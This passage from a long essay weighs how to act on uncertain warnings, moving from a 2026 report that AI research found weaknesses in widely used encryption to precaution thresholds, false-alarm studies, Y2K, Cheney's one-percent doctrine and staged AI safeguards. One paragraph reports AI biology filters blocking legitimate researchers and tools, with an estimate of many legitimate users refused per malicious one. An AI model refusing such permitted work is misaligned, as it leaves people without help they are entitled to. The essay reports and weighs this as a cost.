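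Meanwhile, outsiders tried to work out which algorithms were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) based this partly on which algorithms the NSA told operators to look for and which it still allowed. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) drew a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the NSA's 2025 guidance had already required larger curves and larger RSA keys. If the NSA would have published much the same list without a new attack, the list is only weak evidence of one, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

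Valsorda had a better argument about the type of attack. It probably works on ordinary computers, because nobody has a quantum computer big enough to make a new quantum method a significant threat by itself. That doesn't identify the algorithm. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that the widely used 256-bit curve P-256 was broken. But outsiders can't tell whether that source had seen the finding or was repeating Valsorda's reasoning.

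Schneier added that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A huge group of computers doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. If a new method took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same computers would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, they would need two weeks. Everything the companies said in public is consistent with an attack that takes 40,000 years, and only their assurance that there is no immediate threat is evidence against one that takes two weeks.

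According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That would rule out the worst versions of the story, but the report relies on two anonymous people familiar with the matter.

After a private briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told his followers to "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected, in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. This was sensible advice on what to replace, because all such cryptography will eventually have to be replaced, but it described a far broader discovery than the companies or governments had confirmed. Prince also suggested that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, and later deleted that post,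 according to Sabin (2026) in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*.

Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves to prove who owns what. Its fall in price after Prince's posts is not evidence of a serious flaw, because most traders had only public information. Bitcoin had also been falling since September. After the posts it fell as much as 14 percent, from about $59,300 to near $50,900, and the whole cryptocurrency market lost roughly $200 billion in a day, Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*. By Saturday Bitcoin was at about $43,300. The companies' statement lifted it to nearly $44,700, but the gain was gone by mid-afternoon, The Rupture Brief reports.

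### Putting the questions to the statement

The companies were careful to claim that weaknesses exist, which is the first step toward any harm, and not that anyone can break into a working system. But "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" could describe one curve or several families of algorithms. They also wrote that they had separately found weaknesses, but they may not have found the same ones. If they did, each result would be a check on the other.

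The baseline, meaning who already knew about these weaknesses, is almost completely unknown. Other governments may have found them already. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had known about them, and concludes that only people with access to classified information could say. The companies' discovery mostly helps defenders if a hostile government has had the attack for years, but if nobody else had it, even announcing that it exists gives rivals a reason to look for it.

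The statement gives almost no detail about the test conditions or the models used. The companies don't name the models, which are unreleased, and date the work only to "recent months." The public can't tell how much of the work the models did, so the statement is better evidence about the cryptography than about what AI can do alone.

The companies' interests are also weak evidence of whether a claim is inflated. In an essay for *The New York Times* that weekend, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accused AI companies of profiting from such panics. Parekh, who leans against this view, notes that on the Monday of the RSA rumor, Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation and the company's stock jumped. But Anthropic had the same interests on Monday, when the rumor was false, as on Thursday, when British officials confirmed a different discovery. When a large company moves its encryption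 forward by several years, that is better evidence of what it believes, because the move is expensive and hard to do for show.

Similar questions apply to reassurances. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was correct about public evidence, but the companies were withholding theirs, so the public would have seen none whether or not AI had cracked it. People could therefore infer very little from its absence. The experts still advised businesses to move quickly, and that advice did not depend on settling the question.

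For now, a reader can be fairly confident that at least one algorithm in use has a mathematical weakness, because three American agencies, the NCSC and two rival companies have said so. Government agencies also endorsed the claim about Iraq's aluminum tubes, but that was a judgment about Iraq's intentions, whereas mathematicians with access to a result like this one can check it. There is no good public evidence that anyone is using the weakness to read messages or steal money. The suspicion about 256-bit curves is plausible but still rests mostly on inference and one anonymous source. Most people need only install updates as they arrive, but organizations with long-lived secrets have good reason to hurry even if the attack is slow.

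Later disclosure could settle most of the remaining questions, especially if it included the algorithm, its key sizes, the number of steps the attack takes and whether it needs a quantum computer. An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would support the reassurances. If the attack took two weeks on machines a government could buy, "no immediate threat" would have been threat deflation, or at best a bet that nobody else would find the attack soon.

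The companies can give outsiders something to check without publishing the method. If the attack is practical, independent cryptographers could create a new public key and ask the companies for the matching private key, which nobody should be able to find without such an attack. If the attack is too slow to run, a few outside mathematicians could read the proof under a confidentiality agreement and publish their estimate of the number of steps. The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their research now, using a method the discovery does not affect. When they release the papers, anyone could confirm that the research had not been changed since.

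## The cost of overclaiming and the cost of underreacting

In December 2026 almost nobody could judge how serious the newly found weaknesses in encryption were, but banks and hospitals still had to decide how quickly to replace the encryption they used. People often have to respond to a warning before anyone can tell whether it is inflated. The right response depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm would come from overreacting or underreacting.

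### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a disaster has a probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C, including its side effects, and would avert a share r of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L, because people pay for the precaution whether or not the disaster comes, and it stops only part of the loss. The second amount is smaller when

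p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth taking. If the precaution costs 1, the loss would be 100 and the precaution would avert half of it, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. An improbable danger can therefore deserve a response. If the precaution averted only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 10 percent, so a large potential loss does not by itself justify a precaution that would do little to prevent it.

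Exaggeration cannot help a decision-maker who follows this rule. If the true probability is 3 percent and an adviser says 10, the decision-maker takes the precaution either way. If the true probability is 1 percent and the adviser says 5, the decision-maker gives up 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.5. Exaggerating the probability changes the choice only when the true probability is below the threshold and the claimed one is above it, and then the choice gets worse. Understating the probability also makes the choice worse if it leads the decision-maker to skip a precaution that the true probability would justify.

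### The case for exaggerating

People often don't follow the rule, and in particular they tend to ignore small probabilities. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students play managers who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least about 17 percent. On nights when the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast.

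If a minister treats anything below 5 percent as zero, an adviser who honestly reports a 3 percent danger will get no response, while one who inflates it to 10 percent will get the right response. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state when the government planned its 1950 military buildup, later defended making the case for it "clearer than truth." He thought the average citizen spent less than ten minutes a day on foreign affairs and so had no time for qualifications.

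This argument works only if the adviser knows the true probability and the right threshold, and if the minister never learns to discount what the adviser says. An adviser can also make a small probability noticeable honestly. LeClerc suggests comparing it with the usual level, for example by saying the odds of extreme cold tonight are 3.5 times those on a typical winter night. But he warns that such comparisons can make people too cautious, so the forecast should also give the actual probability.

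The main objection to exaggeration is that it makes later warnings less believable. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 possible dangers, of which 50 (5 percent) are real, and warns about 90 percent of the real ones. If it also warns about 10 percent of the harmless ones, the chance that any one warning is right is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32,

or 32 percent. If the agency gets careless and warns about 40 percent of the harmless ones, it issues 380 false alarms instead of 95, and the chance that a warning is right falls to 11 percent.

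Even 11 percent is well above a threshold of 2 percent, so people should still take cheap precautions when the careless agency warns them. But if a precaution costs 10 instead of 1, its threshold is 20 percent, and only a warning from the careful agency would justify the expense. An agency that exaggerates may therefore be unable to persuade people to take expensive measures when they are needed.

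### Do people stop listening?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described his laboratory studies of false alarms in a 1984 book. He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, let them watch the clock, and measured their heart rate and the electrical conductivity of their skin. After he canceled the shock and threatened them again, they were less afraid. Their fear fell more when the first threat had seemed more probable and when the second threat resembled the first. Explaining afterwards why he had canceled the shock did not restore their fear. But someone who is less afraid may still take shelter, so these results don't show how people would act in a real emergency.

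Tornado warnings in the United States provide evidence from outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of them are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that from 1986 to 2004 tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. But earlier warnings prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused, so Simmons and Sutter doubted that the National Weather Service could reduce casualties by issuing warnings more or less readily.

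In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a severe storm. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But the actual rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought there were, so it is unclear how the rate could have changed their behavior. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

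Other studies found that false alarms had little or no effect. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disasters. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast, whose results also conflicted with earlier evidence that false alarms make the public complacent.

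LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, used the road-salting game to vary the number of false alarms. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving an icy road unsalted cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. A computerized adviser recommended salting at a 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent chance, depending on the group, and between 53 and 68 percent of its recommendations were false alarms. Students made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, but reducing it from 64 to 60 percent made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more. Students followed the advice more often and made better decisions overall, even though the probability had misled some students on borderline nights in the earlier experiment.

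People also seem to lose more trust after a false alarm when they were given only advice, without a probability. In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018), people played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. In the high-cost version, paying made sense only when the forecast showed an unusually high risk. When it did, people who saw the probability paid 88 percent of the time, and people who saw only the advice to pay did so 62 percent of the time. False alarms made both groups less likely to follow such forecasts, but the effect was larger for people who saw only advice.

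These studies suggest that false alarms do reduce the credibility of the people who raise them, usually modestly, but more for those who hide their uncertainty. The findings may not apply well to AI, because people can still disagree years later about whether a warning of AI misuse was a false alarm, whereas a tornado either arrives within the hour or doesn't. When such disagreement persists, someone who exaggerates may keep their credibility for longer than they deserve, and a careful forecaster may get little credit.

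Explaining mistakes probably helps. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London, says that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why a false alarm happened. That conflicts with Breznitz's result, but his volunteers' only reason to value his warnings was to avoid a shock that he controlled.

### Money, wars and blocked research

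Overclaiming damages credibility. It also wastes money and causes needless fear, according to the sociologist Allan Mazur, who compared old health scares with what scientists later learned.

False estimates of a missile gap contributed to both the American and Soviet nuclear buildups. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that year that the country would not have built so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning, and that the Soviet buildup was partly a response to the American one. The false estimates can't explain the whole American buildup, because President Kennedy continued it after intelligence agencies had corrected them.

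The Iraq war was far worse, killing nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and costing the United States hundreds of billions of dollars. The claims about aluminum tubes were only one part of the argument for the war, but they supported its most frightening claim, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

In AI, some safeguards hinder people doing legitimate work. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, complains that Anthropic's limits on biology have frustrated many researchers and hobbyists. He says that SpliceCraft, a program for designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to move genes, can no longer use a leading model. This is one blogger's account and gives no count of the people affected, but some such harm is almost unavoidable. If one in 100,000 people who ask a chatbot about biology means harm, a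 filter that wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will stop about 1,000 legitimate users for every malicious one. Preventing an epidemic may justify this, but the burden on legitimate users still belongs in C.

Exaggerating one danger can also draw attention away from others. Sørensen argues that companies test whether chatbots help complete beginners because that is easy to measure, while trained scientists are the more serious concern. Critics of warnings about human extinction say these warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about present harms. But a legislature's time and a laboratory's budget are more limited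 than public concern, so the experiments don't settle whether the warnings displace work on other harms.

### What waiting costs

Waiting to take a precaution does little harm if the precaution will work just as well once the danger is clear. Waiting is more dangerous when defenses take years to build or the harm is permanent, as when people die or thousands of people download a dangerous model. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if a step can't be undone and better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. The same reasoning applies to precautions that can't be undone, such as going to war.

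The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma." AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough evidence has its own risks. When the report came out, Bengio stressed the problem with waiting. He called the gap between the pace of AI and people's ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge," according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

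The coronavirus pandemic showed in early 2020 how quickly delay can become harmful. On January 31, researchers in Hong Kong estimated that about 76,000 people in Wuhan, China, had caught the new virus and that infections were doubling every 6.4 days. They thought large outbreaks in cities around the world might become inevitable. The United States declared a national emergency six weeks later, enough time for an outbreak doubling at that rate to grow about 95-fold.

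In January 2020, many facts about COVID-19 were still uncertain, including how many infected people would die. But some useful precautions were cheap. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases at almost the same time, around January 20. A week later, South Korean officials asked medical companies to develop a test, and they approved the first one on February 4. If the virus had died out, South Korea would have wasted some test kits. The American government sent out a faulty test and did not let most other laboratories use their own until February 29. By mid-March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, compared with about 60,000 in the United States, which has more than six times the population.

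Epidemiologists at Columbia University later estimated that if Americans had begun staying apart one week earlier in March, more than 30,000 fewer would have died by early May. The estimate comes from a model that assumes people would have complied just as well when the danger was less visible. Acting early also does not justify every measure that follows, or keeping one in place indefinitely. Many American schools stayed closed long after there was good evidence that children were losing a great deal.

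Earlier false alarms may have made people slower to react to COVID-19. In 2009, the World Health Organization declared a flu pandemic that turned out to be mild, and critics accused it of exaggerating. In *Crying Wolf*, Mackie (2011) mentions a warning by risk communication expert Peter Sandman that the public would be very skeptical the next time. In March 2020, however, most people changed their behavior quickly once officials asked them to. Much of the harmful delay came earlier, while officials were still deciding what to do.

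### Y2K, a quiet outcome with two explanations

Mackie also tells an unusual version of the fable about the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf is real but the villagers' noise frightens it away each time they come running. Because they never see it, they decide the boy is lying. Mackie calls this the original tale, although in Aesop's familiar version the boy lies to amuse himself. Her version describes a real problem, because a warning that works can look like a false alarm.

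The Y2K bug is the best-known example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power plants and government payments could fail at midnight on December 31, 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. The new year began with few serious failures.

That outcome is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. If the bug was mostly harmless, a quiet New Year was almost certain. If it was dangerous and programmers fixed nearly all of it, the chance of a quiet New Year might have been 90 percent. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now be about 53 percent confident that the bug was mostly harmless.

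Comparing places that prepared differently is more informative. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was unnecessary, because countries that had done little, such as Italy, and small businesses that had done almost nothing also had few problems. In December 1999 the American government was worried enough about Russia and three of its neighbors to let nonessential embassy staff and their families leave, but those countries also came through without major failures.

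The comparison has weaknesses. Russia relied less on computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could also learn from others which systems mattered, and they received corrected software from companies such as Microsoft and IBM, whose customers elsewhere had demanded it. Countries that spent little therefore still benefited from repairs. Their experience shows that some of the extra spending elsewhere was probably wasted, but it does not show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

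Individual failures show that the Y2K bug was real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages for months and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Similar errors in banking and pension systems could have done great damage. Warnings about custom-written business software therefore seem to have been justified, but predictions of general collapse seem inflated, and much of the late spending on checking ordinary equipment was probably excessive.

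### The one-percent doctrine

In November 2001 Vice President Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

Cheney was right that a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack deserves a response, but he was wrong to treat it like a certainty. If the loss is again 100 and a precaution averts half of it, the precaution is worth up to 0.5 at a probability of 1 percent and up to 50 at 100 percent. A government that treats a 1 percent chance as a certainty is willing to pay a hundred times what the precaution is worth, and it will face many 1 percent dangers.

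The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the deeper objection that precautions create dangers too. There was surely at least a 1 percent chance that invading Iraq would lead to a disastrous civil war. If Cheney had treated that as a certainty as well, the doctrine would have required him both to invade and not to invade. The objection applies equally to strict versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger even without proof.

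The doctrine also makes threat inflation easier. Once officials have decided to respond as though a danger were certain, they have little reason to find out how likely it is, and they may start describing it as certain. By contrast, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, it said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the danger threshold that required them.

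### Acting in stages

Officials usually have options between doing nothing and doing everything. In February 1976 a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The American government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but by December the government had vaccinated more than 40 million people. It stopped that month because some of them had developed a rare paralysis.

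Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination program for the government, criticized officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Making and storing it would have cost far less than a mass campaign and still saved months if the flu had spread. In 2020 the government separated the two decisions. It paid companies to produce coronavirus vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked, but allowed no doses outside the trials until the results were in.

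The threshold rule shows why stages help. Here are three possible responses to a dangerous AI model, with made-up costs and a possible loss of 100:

| Response | Total cost | Share of loss averted | Better than the row above when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for misuse | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Limit who can use it | 1 | 50% | 3% |
| Ban it | 20 | 80% | 63% |

Compared with doing nothing, the ban is worth its cost at any probability above 25 percent. But limited access averts half the loss for a cost of 1, and the ban costs 19 more to avert another 30 percent of the loss, so the ban is the better choice only above 63 percent. Someone who wants a drastic measure can make it look much more attractive by comparing it only with inaction.

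AI companies have adopted a version of this approach in their "if-then" commitments, in which they promise particular safeguards once a model reaches a particular ability. This lets people agree on a response before they agree on how soon the danger will arrive. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find that many of the companies' thresholds for hacking rely only on tests of ability or on a few narrow scenarios. Google's, for example, refers to "sufficient uplift" without giving a number. Jackson and colleagues propose quantitative thresholds, calculated with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many events so that new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others.

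This would connect the companies' thresholds more closely to the decision rule, which depends on the probability of harm and not on ability alone. It could also make guesses look more precise than they are, since nobody has good data on how many people would try to misuse a model. It would help to publish a range for each estimate and check whether the recommended safeguard changes within that range.

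### Paying for evidence first

Sometimes the best first response to a warning is to find out more. Suppose a disaster has a 3 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. The same precaution as before costs 1 and averts half of that loss. Taking it immediately gives an expected total cost of 2.5. If a perfect test could first show whether the disaster was coming, people would pay for the precaution only in the 3 percent of cases where they needed it, and the expected total would fall to 1.53. The test would be worth up to 0.97, almost as much as the precaution costs.

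The test loses most of its value if it takes too long. If waiting for the result reduced the share of the loss that the precaution could avert from half to a quarter, the test would be worth 0.22. When a test is slow, it often makes sense to take a cheap, reversible precaution while it runs.

The Corona satellites were a good purchase by this standard. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said privately that space photography alone had been worth ten times what the United States had spent on its whole space program, because it showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Before the satellite photographs, he said, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

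Laboratory trials could do something similar for claims about AI and biology. Even a trial as large as Active Site's costs little compared with an epidemic or years of needless restrictions on research. But these trials are slow, so someone has to fund the next one before knowing which models will need testing.
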